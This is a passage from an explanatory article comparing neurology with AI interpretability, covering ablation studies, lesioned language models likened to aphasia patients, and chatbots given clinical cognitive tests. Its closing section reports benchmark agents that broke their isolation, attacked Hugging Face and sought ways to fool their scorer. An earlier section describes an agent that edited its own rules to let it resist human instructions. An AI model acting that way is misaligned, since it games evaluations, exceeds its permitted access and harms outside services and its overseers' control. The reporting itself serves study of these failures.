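If the task instead needed both A and B, the credit would go to whichever was switched on second, and each would again get one half. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether the task needs both parts or just either one. Ablating one part at a time does show this, because removing either A or B would now cause a total loss. A researcher needs the results for single parts and for combinations to know how the parts work together.

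Multi-site ablation supplies those results by ablating parts in many combinations, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers have to test a sample of them or start from what they already know.

Gong and colleagues ablated each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already missing, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. The ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers first removed a different set of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups were specific to the three main heads. The method works only if someone has already found the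 main heads. Neurologists have even less choice, because the combinations of damage they see depend on where strokes occur.

### What should replace the missing part?

Later layers always need some number from an ablated neuron, and zero isn't a neutral choice. Imagine a neuron that outputs 12 for a true statement and 8 for the matching false one. Ahmad and colleagues place such values on a scale where the normal value is +1, the value for the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither, is 0. For the true statement in this example,

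position on the scale = (value − 10) / 2

An output of zero is therefore at −5, so zeroing the neuron removes its evidence that the statement is true and also puts the neuron five times as far on the false side as the false statement would. The later layers may never have received such a value in training, so their response could reveal little about what the neuron normally does. This is the out-of-distribution objection to ablation. A stroke also puts a brain into an unfamiliar state, but patients have usually had days or weeks to adapt before they take a detailed test.

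Replacing the output with its average over many inputs disrupts the network less. If the average is 10, the neuron no longer indicates whether the statement is true, and later layers still receive about their usual level of input. But an average can be unnatural too, since a neuron that always outputs either 0 or 20 may have an average of 10, which it never outputs. McGrath and colleagues replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, which gives realistic values but brings in information about the wrong prompt. The results varied so much with the choice of prompt that the researchers averaged them over 15 prompts.

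*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* acknowledges the objection and treats its ablations as a stress test rather than a guide to what each part normally does. Setting weights to their average instead of zero gave similar results. This is only mildly reassuring, because a network's weights tend to scatter around zero, so their average is usually close to zero anyway.

The objection also applies to the critical neurons. Qin and colleagues found that setting them to zero did more harm than multiplying their activations by other factors. If these neurons normally have large and steady outputs, the model may collapse only because later layers need that steady level, not because the neurons carry information about the text. Fixing each neuron at its average output would test this, because a model that needs only the steady level should keep working.

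## Do damaged language models fail like people with aphasia?

Ablation studies usually measure how much worse a network performs. Clinicians also note what kinds of mistakes a person makes, and over the past 150 years they have identified patterns in the mistakes of people with aphasia. In 2025 and 2026 several teams looked for the same patterns in damaged language models. Finding them would be the most direct evidence yet that neurologists' methods can help explain AI behaviour, provided that the patterns also reveal something about the damage.

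### How people with aphasia speak

Clinicians classify aphasia mainly by whether someone speaks fluently, understands other people and can repeat what they hear. The Western Aphasia Battery, a widely used set of tests, assigns a type on this basis, along with a score from 0 to 100 for how well the person uses language.

People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out small words and word endings, though they understand others fairly well. When retelling Cinderella, they might say "girl … sweep … ball … shoe". People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently and sometimes at length, but they use wrong words and sounds, convey little, and understand others poorly. They might say "she was all in the kettle and then they danced the florring".

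People with conduction aphasia speak fluently and understand fairly well but have trouble repeating things. They also make sound errors and often try to correct them, as in "slicker, slippy, slipper". Anomic aphasia is usually the mildest type and mainly makes it hard to find the right word. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* quotes a speaker with anomic aphasia who said "the prince he found the the thing and he was looking for her".

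People with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms, so researchers often compare error profiles instead. An error profile is the share of a person's responses that falls into each category. The Philadelphia Naming Test, for instance, asks people to name 175 drawings. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, illustrate its categories with possible responses to a drawing of a butterfly:

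| Category | Response |
|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly |
| Semantic error (related in meaning) | moth |
| Formal error (a real word that sounds similar) | buttercup |
| Mixed error (related in both ways) | dragonfly |
| Unrelated error | table |
| Neologism (not a word) | flitterfly |
| No response | silence, or "I don't know" |

### From a model's errors to a brain lesion

Fridriksson's team used this test and a sentence-completion test in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. The team's database covered 410 people with aphasia after a stroke, but only 214 had the data needed for the naming analysis and 184 for sentence completion. The language model was LLaVA 1.6, which has 13 billion parameters and accepts pictures as well as text.

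In the first of the method's three stages, the team fitted a formula for each of 24 regions in the left half of the brain. Each formula uses a patient's error profile to predict how much of the region is damaged. The formulas worked best for a large bundle of nerve fibres, where those based on naming errors explained 26% of the variation in damage among patients and those based on sentence completion explained 21%. The team calls its predictions moderately to highly accurate, which overstates how well they worked.

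In the second stage, the team damaged the model one layer at a time by changing some of the layer's weights:

w′ = w × (1 + ε)

Here w is the original weight, and ε is a random number with an average of zero. A setting consists of a layer, the share of it that the team damaged, and the typical size of ε. The team discarded settings where the model made almost no errors, hardly responded, or made errors of almost only one kind. This left 1,987 settings for naming and 2,228 for sentence completion.

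In the last stage, the team put each damaged model's error profile into the formulas to predict a brain lesion. It then found the five patients with the most similar error profiles, averaged their real lesions, and measured how well this average correlated with the prediction. It did the same with five patients picked at random. The similar patients' lesions matched the prediction better than the random patients' lesions in 67.1% of settings for naming and 68.3% for sentence completion, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

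However, the correlation rose by an average of only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The median rise for naming was 0.073, so in some settings the similar patients must have matched much worse than random ones, pulling the average down. The reported odds against chance, more than 10²³ to 1 for naming, are also overstated because they were calculated as if the settings were independent. All the settings come from one model and share the same patients, and neighbouring settings probably produce similar errors.

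### Does the match depend on the language model?

A more basic problem is that the predicted lesion and the five patients both come from the same error profile. Suppose that the formula for one region is

damage = 10% + half the share of sound errors

If a damaged model makes 40% sound errors, the formula predicts 30% damage. The five patients who make about 40% sound errors will also tend to have about 30% damage, because the team fitted the formula to them and to similar patients. A made-up profile with 40% sound errors would match the patients just as well, so the agreement may show only that the formulas describe the patients.

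The comparison with random patients can't rule this out, since it changes the patients but keeps the model's error profile. A better control would run the same procedure on altered profiles, for example with the error categories shuffled. The paper reports no such control. If shuffled profiles also beat random patients about two-thirds of the time, we could conclude nothing about language models from the result.

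The team argues that arbitrary errors would either fail to match or lead to anatomically vague predictions. This could be true of errors unlike any patient's. But the formulas produce a prediction for every profile, and every profile has five nearest patients, so a made-up profile that happened to fall within the human range should do well.

The same objection applies to the study's anatomical result. In people, errors of meaning tend to go with damage along a lower route through the temporal lobe, and errors of sound with damage along an upper route towards the frontal lobe. The formulas predicted damage on the lower route for damaged models that made many errors of meaning, and on the upper route for those that made many errors of sound. The team acknowledges that this pattern may come from the patient data used to derive the formulas.

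So the study's main contribution is the more modest finding that a damaged language model can produce error profiles within the range seen in patients. The missing control would be especially useful if an independent team ran it, because Fridriksson has a commercial interest in the method.

### A damaged model for every patient

Yang, Guan, Fridriksson and colleagues asked how closely a damaged model could match an individual patient. They gave the same model the naming test and compared its errors with those of 278 patients. They damaged each of the model's 40 layers in 100 ways and repeated each variation with 50 sets of random numbers, for a total of 200,000 runs. For each patient, they looked for the run with the closest error counts. An error category matched if the run's count differed from the patient's by no more than people's counts normally vary when they take the test twice.

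The search found a match in at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of patients, and in all seven for 79.5%. The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs there were to choose from. If only one run in a thousand matched a given patient, a search through 4,000 independent runs would still find a match 98% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by drawing only five settings at a time. At least one of the five matched 34.9% of patients in six or more categories. They repeated this with artificial profiles, in which each category had the same range of counts as in the damaged models but varied independently of the others. These matched 25.8% of patients. The damaged models therefore combined errors in a somewhat more human way than the artificial profiles did. But the advantage disappeared when a match required only five categories, with the damaged models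 matching 62.7% of patients and the artificial profiles 63.4%. The researchers say their main results greatly exceed this baseline, but the artificial profiles had only five tries per patient.

The clearest mismatch is in formal errors, in which a similar-sounding word replaces the intended one. The model could produce them, as when it called a pear a "Pair", but even in the most susceptible layer they made up only about 8.4% of responses, compared with an average of 38% among patients who mostly make this kind of error. This makes sense because a person has to assemble a word's sounds before saying it, whereas a language model picks written tokens and has no stage whose failure would naturally produce such errors.

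Even when a patient's and a model's errors fall into the same category, their causes may differ. The naming test puts a patient and a model that give no response in the same category. The patient is often trying to answer but cannot find the word. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone* suggests that the model may give no response because the damage has disrupted its ability to generate any text.

The two studies also reached opposite conclusions about the earliest layers of the same model. In Fridriksson's first study these layers seemed robust, and the team suggested that such layers could perhaps be removed to make models smaller. Yang and colleagues found that the earliest layer was the most vulnerable. When they damaged it, the model named 20.2% of the pictures correctly on average, compared with 71.9% when they damaged the last layer. They used stronger noise, which might explain the difference.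 The first team also discarded settings where the model almost stopped responding, which may have hidden the worst failures in the early layers.

### From the errors back to the damage

Neurologists infer the site of a lesion from a patient's symptoms. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, tried this with LLaVA. They trained a small network to infer from the model's responses which layer they had damaged, how much of it, and how strong the noise was. The network's inputs included the error counts and many other details of the responses, such as the model's confidence.

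It identified the exact layer that was damaged in 14.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% by guessing, and came within five layers in 77.6% of cases, compared with 27.5% by guessing. Its estimates of how much of the layer was damaged explained 57% of the variation. The errors therefore indicate roughly where the damage is.

The researchers then damaged a fresh copy of the model in the way the network had inferred, and checked whether it made the same kinds of errors. By their standard, the copy was a close match in 81.4% of cases, but that standard is lenient. A model that gives 90% correct answers and 10% no response would count as a close match to one that gives 70% and 30%, because the two profiles have a similarity of 0.96 (the threshold is 0.85) and a correlation of 0.95 (the threshold is 0.90).

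They also tested how much the layer mattered. In a repeat of the experiment, the rate of close matches was 79.9%. The rate fell to 62.8% when they chose the layer at random, and to 42.4% when they replaced the inferred share and strength of the damage with their averages. The errors depend more on how much damage there is than on where it is. This limits what an examiner could learn, since a doctor can usually see how severe a patient's aphasia is without any theory of the brain.

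Finally, the researchers gave the network the error profiles of patients. It assigned people with Broca's aphasia to layer 12 on average and people with anomic aphasia to layer 23. Only one of the 15 pairs of groups differed reliably in their assigned layers. The network also assigned a layer to people whose strokes had left them without aphasia, about 18 on average. People don't have layers, so there is no way to check these assignments. Yang and colleagues don't claim that layers correspond to brain regions. They found a clearer link between the patients' diagnoses and the inferred amount of damage than between the diagnoses and the assigned layers.

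### A wider range of symptoms

Naming pictures reveals little about grammar or conversation. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, a Stanford study, therefore uses the Text Aphasia Battery, a clinical test adapted for systems that only read and write. It tests the writing of short connected passages, such as a description of a happy childhood memory, as well as word comprehension, sentence comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks whether each of 21 symptoms is present in each answer.

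The team studied five models of about 1 billion parameters. Each layer has seven main weight matrices, four in the attention stage and three in the feed-forward stage. The researchers set between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero, asked the model 20 questions, and repeated this for every matrix in every layer. They collected 112,426 answers.

Some answers resembled aphasic speech. When the researchers asked one damaged model to describe a boy pushing a girl, it wrote "The girl is the girl. She has a thing. The boy has a thing." Other damaged models wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over, or produced only the word "the".

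For comparison, the team scored 6,000 samples of human speech in the same way. Of these, 5,000 came from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. The rates were very different:

| Symptom | People | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Getting stuck in repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
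| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set that human experts had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts had a combination of symptoms that fits a classic type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 model texts. The team concludes that the patterns of human aphasia depend heavily on how people learn and process language, and don't result from damage to just any system that handles language.

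But much of this difference existed before the damage. In connected text, the group of symptoms that includes repetition and going off topic had an average rate of 33.4% in the damaged models and 32.3% in the intact ones. For symptoms of lost meaning, the averages were 4.3% and 4.4%. We therefore learn much more from the comparison with patients about how small language models write than about how damage changes them. The averages include mild damage, as well as damage to late layers, which had almost no effect.

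Repetition also depends on how the program picks tokens. The team usually set it to pick the most probable token each time, which encourages loops. When the team added some randomness and a penalty for repeated words, one kind of damage that had caused many loops no longer caused any. A fairer test would subtract the intact model's symptoms from the damaged model's, subtract healthy speakers' symptoms from patients', and compare the results.

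The results within the models are more reliable because the team compared damaged models with one another. Damage to the feed-forward stage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, whereas damage to the attention stage disproportionately affected fluency and the form of words. The difference was in broadly the same direction in all five models, but it was small. When the researchers used the symptoms to predict which stage was damaged in models or settings held back for testing, they were right only 55–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The symptoms differed on average, but not enough to diagnose a single case.

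Symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. Problems with meaning and grammar were most common after damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and word form were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the model. The location of this later peak is less certain because these symptoms were rare. Gemini's judgements of the symptoms were also imperfect. Its agreement with human experts on six of the most important symptoms ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

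### Searching for aphasia

Other researchers have looked for damage that produces a particular type of aphasia, and Chengcheng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had found it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes how they set to zero the weights that mattered most for predicting healthy people's stories. They then assigned each damaged model to the group of patients whose speech its answer most resembled. This procedure always assigns a type, since even nonsense will resemble one group more than the others. Human experts who read the text judged that it showed malfunction rather than aphasia.

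A separate team led by Yifan Wang switched off some of the specialised subnetworks in certain large models. According to Yang, Guan and colleagues, the results resembled Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia when the team checked them against patients' speech and the Western Aphasia Battery. The Stanford team also found some resemblances, but objects that matching a broad type of aphasia can hide large differences in individual symptoms.

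To avoid mistaking nonsense for aphasia, *Language Impairment as a Lens* trained a classifier on both human speech and 259 examples of scrambled output from damaged models. The human speech came from transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier sorts a text into healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, or scrambled output. It was right on 83.3% of the texts it hadn't seen before.

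The researchers used the classifier to search for attention heads whose loss would produce a chosen type:

1. Switch off each head by itself, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then considers the chosen type.
2. Switch off heads together, in order of rank, until the classifier gives the chosen type a probability of more than 50%.
3. Switch heads back on one at a time, or in batches, as long as the probability stays above 50%.

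In the Cinderella task, they generally also required the damaged model to say it knew the story, to exclude models that had forgotten it.

The search succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, which covered seven models, two tasks and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's). When the researchers tried Chengcheng Wang's method on the same 42, it succeeded in two. This comparison favours the new method, because the same classifier guided the search and scored the result. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers, so it is unlikely that the search succeeded only by finding answers the classifier mislabelled.

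Even so, some of the successes are puzzling. With 101 heads switched off, Llama-2-13B-chat told the story of Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier gave this an 89% probability of being Broca's aphasia. But people with Broca's aphasia tend to leave out small words, and five of the eight complete words in this output are small ones, such as "to" and "of".

### What can such a search prove?

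The search shows that there is a set of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answer look aphasic. That may not be surprising, because a model with 1,024 heads has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, and a search that selects sets by the classifier's output could succeed even if the model's organisation had nothing in common with a brain's. If the heads performed a function that people with Broca's aphasia have lost, a model without them should show signs of Broca's aphasia on any topic, as a patient would.

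The researchers tested this with the other story and with the requests for connected text from the Text Aphasia Battery. Across 184 answers from models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage, the classifier found the intended type only once. The damage did make the models worse in general. They answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 before the damage. But the type of aphasia was mostly specific to the answer that the search had used.

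The results of switching heads back on are also evidence against the idea that the model had lost a function. When the researchers restored a single head while the model read the prompt, the aphasic pattern usually disappeared, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled and only 13% sounded like healthy speech. If a set of heads had handled grammar, restoring one should have improved the grammar a little or had no effect. Instead, the aphasic answer seems to have depended on a precise combination of faults.

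The damage that produced Broca-like speech also overlapped heavily with the damage that produced Wernicke-like speech. For the same model and task, the two sets of heads typically shared 54% of the smaller set, about three times the overlap expected by chance. Heads that pushed an answer towards one type usually pushed it towards the other too. In people, the two types of aphasia differ sharply in fluency and typically follow damage to different parts of the brain. The researchers describe the functions in the model as isolated in discrete circuits but densely entangled, and their evidence supports the entanglement better than the isolation.

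They had more success with steering. For each type of aphasia, they steered a model along the difference between its average activations for transcripts of patients and for transcripts of healthy speakers. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new requests, compared with 1 of 139 after damage to the same models. However, steering doesn't remove anything from a model. The steered model may just be imitating the style of the transcripts, as a healthy actor could, and an imitation doesn't show which parts of the model are necessary for normal speech.

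Steering the damaged models away from aphasia did not repair them either. Removing the direction for the relevant type of aphasia eliminated the aphasic pattern in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the new answers were scrambled. Removing a random direction eliminated the pattern almost as often.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies reach opposite conclusions partly because they compare different things with patients:

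| Study | Damage | Task | What counts as the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Noise throughout one layer | Naming pictures | The best match for each patient |
| *Artificial Aphasias* | Weights in one matrix set to zero | 20 varied questions | The average of all damaged models |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens* | Selected attention heads switched off | A story or a recipe | Any set of heads that the classifier accepts |

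The answer probably depends most on how researchers select their results. If one damaged model in a thousand resembles a given patient, a team that looks for the best match will report that damaged models can fail like patients, while a team that averages its results will report that they usually don't. Both would be right, but the average is more informative for explaining AI behaviour, because nobody chooses real faults to make a model resemble a patient.

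The type of damage could explain why large models broke easily in one study but not in the other. The Stanford team detected no symptoms when it set weights to zero in a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, while noise in a single layer often crippled LLaVA, which has 13 billion. Setting weights to zero silences part of a layer, and the rest of the model continues to work with the output of the other layers. The noise that Yang, Guan and colleagues used was strong enough to reverse the sign of between 18% and 31% of the weights it affected. A layer damaged in this way can add large errors to the residual stream and so disrupt every later layer. Silencing is arguably closer to a stroke, because dead brain tissue sends no signals, but the noise produced closer matches with patients.

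A naming test gives a model fewer ways to differ from a patient than a test that includes longer answers. Researchers reduce the naming answers to seven counts, some of which are usually small. Patients averaged only 1.6 mixed errors on 175 pictures, so a model that makes hardly any will match many patients in that category. The Stanford team compared models and people on 19 symptoms, including several that can appear only in longer answers. A damaged model might match a patient's seven counts but, when asked about its childhood, repeat one sentence until the program stops it.

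### What would settle it

Researchers could test whether a damaged model resembles a patient in more than its error counts by using it to predict behaviour they hadn't used to choose the damage. They could fit the damage to the patient's naming errors and then, without changing it, predict how the patient completes sentences. They could also predict which pictures the patient will misname. The studies of naming compare only error totals, but two patients who each make 20 semantic errors may make them on quite different pictures.

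The predictions would need to be compared with strong baselines, such as another patient with a similar error profile, or a simple statistical formula that uses the severity of the patient's aphasia and how common each word is. A third baseline is the small networks that researchers have built since the 1990s to reproduce aphasic naming errors. A model with 13 billion parameters should do better than these networks if its knowledge of language makes a difference. Fridriksson's team has already tested many of its patients on both naming and sentence completion, so much of the necessary human data exists.

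If the damaged model predicted a patient's new errors better than these competitors, the similarity would extend beyond the counts that the researchers had fitted. But it might still not help anyone understand the model. For that, damage to the same part would have to produce the same type of error across many prompts, and preferably in several models. In *Language Impairment as a Lens*, the intended type of error survived in only one of 184 answers. The Stanford team found differences between attention and feed-forward damage that recurred across models, but they were too small to identify the damaged part in an individual case.

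## Can a neurological examination find what is wrong with an AI system?

The researchers who ablated language models knew what they had damaged before they looked at the errors. A neurologist who meets a new patient has to work out whether there is any damage and where it is. Engineers are in a similar position when an AI system misbehaves, although usually nobody has damaged the system.

### From a drooping eyelid to the midbrain

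A neurologist typically goes through five steps:

1. Take a history, which covers what the patient noticed, how quickly it came on and what other illnesses they have.
2. Examine the patient for signs such as weakness or abnormal reflexes.
3. Work out where a lesion would have to be to produce those signs.
4. Work out what could have caused a lesion there, given the history.
5. Order a test that could confirm or refute the answer, often a brain scan.

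Suppose a 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure suddenly sees double, and within minutes her left arm and leg are weak. A neurologist finds that her right eyelid droops, her right pupil is large and her right eye points down and outwards. The reflexes in her left arm and leg are unusually brisk, which suggests a problem in the brain or spinal cord rather than in the nerves of the limbs.

The fibres that control the left limbs start in the right half of the brain, run down through the brainstem and cross to the left near its lower end. Damage at many points along this route could explain the weakness, but at most of these points it would not affect the eye. The eye signs point to the right third cranial nerve, which lifts the eyelid, narrows the pupil and moves the eye. A swollen artery pressing on that nerve could explain the eye signs but not the weakness. The nerve leaves the brain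 at the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, close to the fibres for the left limbs. A single lesion at the front of the right midbrain would therefore explain both the eye signs and the weakness.

The speed of onset suggests a stroke, since a tumour's symptoms would usually develop over weeks or months. A scan can then show whether the midbrain is damaged. In a real emergency the doctors would order the scan at once and do much of this reasoning while they waited.

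The third step works because the wiring of the brainstem is much the same in everyone. It also assumes that one lesion caused all the signs, which is likely but not certain when they appear together.

### The same steps with an AI system

Suppose a shop's chatbot starts refusing every refund. The engineers can take a history by reading its logs, and find that the refusals began just after the shop added a warning about fraud to the chatbot's instructions. They can examine the chatbot by sending it the same request many times, changing the price or the reason each time. To confirm the cause, they can delete the warning and repeat the requests the chatbot refused. This is a better test of the cause than a brain scan, because a scan may show a lesion but can't show what the patient would be like without it.

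Working out the lesion's location is the step with no good counterpart. The chatbot has no lesion, because its network is doing what its training and instructions lead it to do. The engineers could still look for the parts of the network that produce the refusals, but they would need to ablate or record from the network, because they couldn't identify those parts from its replies alone. They also have no standard map of such networks.

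*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) nevertheless proposes a full clinical discipline for AI models, with its own methods of diagnosis and treatment. Jeong, who has a medical degree, compares current research on models' internals to anatomy, and writes: "We can image the brain. We cannot yet practice neurology." He argues that doctors and AI engineers face the same problem because both look after complex systems whose internal states they can't observe directly. But the same argument would support borrowing from car mechanics, who also use the customer's account, a test drive and a diagnostic test. And engineers with access to a model can observe its internal states, even if they struggle to interpret them.

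One of Jeong's examples shows the value of a history. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, had a file that described its personality and rules. Over 30 days, the human operator changed the file twice and the agent changed it 12 times. One of the agent's changes gave it the right to push back against human instructions. The model's parameters stayed the same, so a scan of them would have found no difference, but the record of edits showed what had happened.

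Jeong has named several disorders, such as "Shell Drift Syndrome", and drawn up criteria for diagnosing them. He acknowledges that little of this has been tested. Three of the five layers of his diagnostic framework are still only concepts, and he calls the part about treatment entirely theoretical. A medical diagnosis is useful because it helps predict how an illness will develop and which treatments will work. Until someone shows that models with the same "syndrome" share a cause or respond to the same remedy, the name adds little to a description of what the model did.

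### A dementia test for chatbots

In the best-known attempt to treat AI models as patients, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a test of about ten minutes that doctors use to screen people for early dementia. *Age against the machine* appeared in the Christmas 2024 issue of the *BMJ*, a medical journal that often publishes light-hearted research at that time of year. The maximum score on the test is 30, and 26 or more usually counts as normal. ChatGPT-4o scored 26, ChatGPT-4 and Claude scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16.

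According to BMJ Group (2024), the journal's publisher, all the models failed tasks that need visual abstraction and executive function, which includes planning and switching between rules. The researchers concluded that almost all the models showed signs of mild cognitive impairment. They added, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Age against the machine*, that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tend to do worse. Live Science used the comparison in its headline, *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*.

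Dementia is a decline from an earlier level, so a doctor who sees a low score wants to know what the person could do before. The test makes a small allowance for earlier ability by giving an extra point to people with 12 years of education or less. But a released model doesn't decline, because its parameters stay the same unless someone changes them. Gemini 1.0 did worse than later models because its developers built a weaker model, and there is no reason to think it ever did better.

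The researchers acknowledge that brains and language models differ in essential ways. They also warn that poor visual reasoning could limit the use of chatbots in clinics. This warning was reasonable for the models they tested, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with dementia.

Results like these go out of date quickly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a different test, of spatial working memory, in which a model searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to keep track of where it has looked. These are some of the scores on the easy version, where 1 is perfect:

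| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.04 |

All five models came out in 2025. Someone who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 when it was released in May might have concluded that language models in general have this weakness, but GPT-5, released in August, did almost perfectly. GLM 4.6V gave about 28 invalid answers per game, while the other models averaged less than one. Part of its low score may therefore be due to trouble with the rules or the answer format rather than with memory.

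### Good at objects, bad at lines

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) ran a much more thorough examination in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*. They gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the best models available in late 2024. The tests included 29 from batteries that clinicians and researchers use with patents and 22 from a toolbox based on experimental psychology. In total, the tests used 1,586 images or sets of images.

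The researchers had human norms for every test, 24 from published scores and the rest from 60 people recruited online. Clinicians usually call a deficit significant when a patient scores more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy people. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude had significant deficits on 18 of 50 tests and Gemini on 16. The remaining test was not counted because it had no published standard deviation. If scores followed a normal distribution, a healthy person would fall that low on about one test in 50 (2.3%).

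The three models had similar strengths and weaknesses. They did slightly better than people at recognising objects, including objects shown as outlines or silhouettes, but much worse at comparing simple features such as the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles. They named separate letters and shapes as well as people did, but did considerably worse when the letters and shapes overlapped.

This profile would be strange in a patient. People who can't match simple shapes because of brain damage usually can't recognise drawings of objects either, so a doctor who found such a severe problem with shapes would expect trouble with objects too. That expectation would be wrong for these models. Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest this is because the models learned from pictures with captions, and captions often name objects but seldom mention the angle of a line.

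Some of the deficits may be less severe than they sound. One of the clinical batteries has only five trials per test. If healthy people average 98% on such a test with a standard deviation of 4 points, the threshold is 90%, and a single mistake puts a model below it. The type of question may also have affected the profile, because the models mostly had to name something in the object recognition tests but had to compare images in many of the simpler tests. A fair comparison would use both types of question at every level of difficulty.

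Finding a real deficit doesn't show what causes it. A model might fail to compare two lines because the part that processes images loses information about their lengths, or because the part that writes the answer can't use that information. Tangtartharakul and Storrs cite a study of open models that supports the second explanation. They couldn't check this in the models they tested because the developers don't let outsiders see the activations.

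### What gives a score its meaning

A doctor uses norms to judge how unusual a score is, but relies on earlier patients with known damage to interpret a low one. For instance, when someone asked to cross out every line on a page misses those on the left, the doctor suspects damage to the right half of the brain, because many earlier patients who did this had such damage. Human norms can show how far a language model's scores are from people's, but no comparable collection of cases links its scores to known faults. The attempts to identify the damaged layer in LLaVA from its naming errors are a start, but their training data came from artificial damage, which an intact model doesn't have.

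Doctors also rely on the fact that people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who does badly on one memory test will probably do badly on another, so it makes sense to say they have a poor memory. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on versions of 13 human tasks and checked whether results on some tasks predicted results on others. Grouping the tasks by the mental ability they are supposed to measure gave no reliable advantage over grouping them at random. If that result holds, a diagnosis such as "poor working memory" may be of little use in predicting how a model will do on the next memory task.

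In the same study, models resembled people on one measure but differed on another. In an n-back task, people see a series of letters and respond when the current letter matches the one n places earlier. With n = 2, the last letter of K, B, K is a match. The last letter of K, B, B is a lure, which doesn't match but may tempt people to respond because they have just seen a B. Like people, the models responded more often to lures than to other non-matching letters. But they made far more false alarms than people did on those other letters, so the similarity on lures doesn't mean that they did the task the way people do.

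A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In the dementia test, the doctor reads out five words and asks for them again about five minutes later. The Gemini models failed this part, although the words were presumably still in the conversation, where the models could read them. The failure therefore wasn't forgetting in the usual sense. A chatbot that passes hasn't shown a good memory either, since it is more like a patient who can still see the list.

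A model can pass because the test, or something very like it, was in its training data. The dementia test's questions and scoring rules are easy to find online. Tangtartharakul and Storrs reduced this risk by scanning printed tests and generating new images, so the models couldn't have seen most of the pictures before. Researchers can also detect memorised answers by altering the task slightly. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, reports that the models' apparent abilities often collapse under such changes. A chatbot might fail to draw a clock merely because it has to build the picture out of typed characters, so the review goes too far when it treats failures on the dementia test as symptoms of a fundamental lack of deep understanding.

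Some tests make little sense for a model. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults, measures verbal, visual and memory skills as well as processing speed. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted subtests for the first three and left out speed. This is sensible, since a chatbot's speed depends heavily on its hardware, but it means the results don't add up to an IQ in the usual sense.

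A neurologist's follow-up to a failed test may be more useful than the score. When a patient can't draw a clock, the doctor checks whether they can see the page, hold the pen and say where the hands should go. An examiner can do much the same with a chatbot by asking it to say where the hands should go, and then which of several finished clocks is right. If it succeeds at both, the problem is probably in the drawing.

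### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in three outside investigators for six days: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

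Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's designers estimated that this was impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. The agents found a shortcut to the answers, but they had inferred from a paper on the benchmark that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many reasoned that Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. METR concludes that the main motive for the attack seems to have been to get this information rather than to steal answers.

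METR had a language model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought as they joined. The agents could have more than one reason:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

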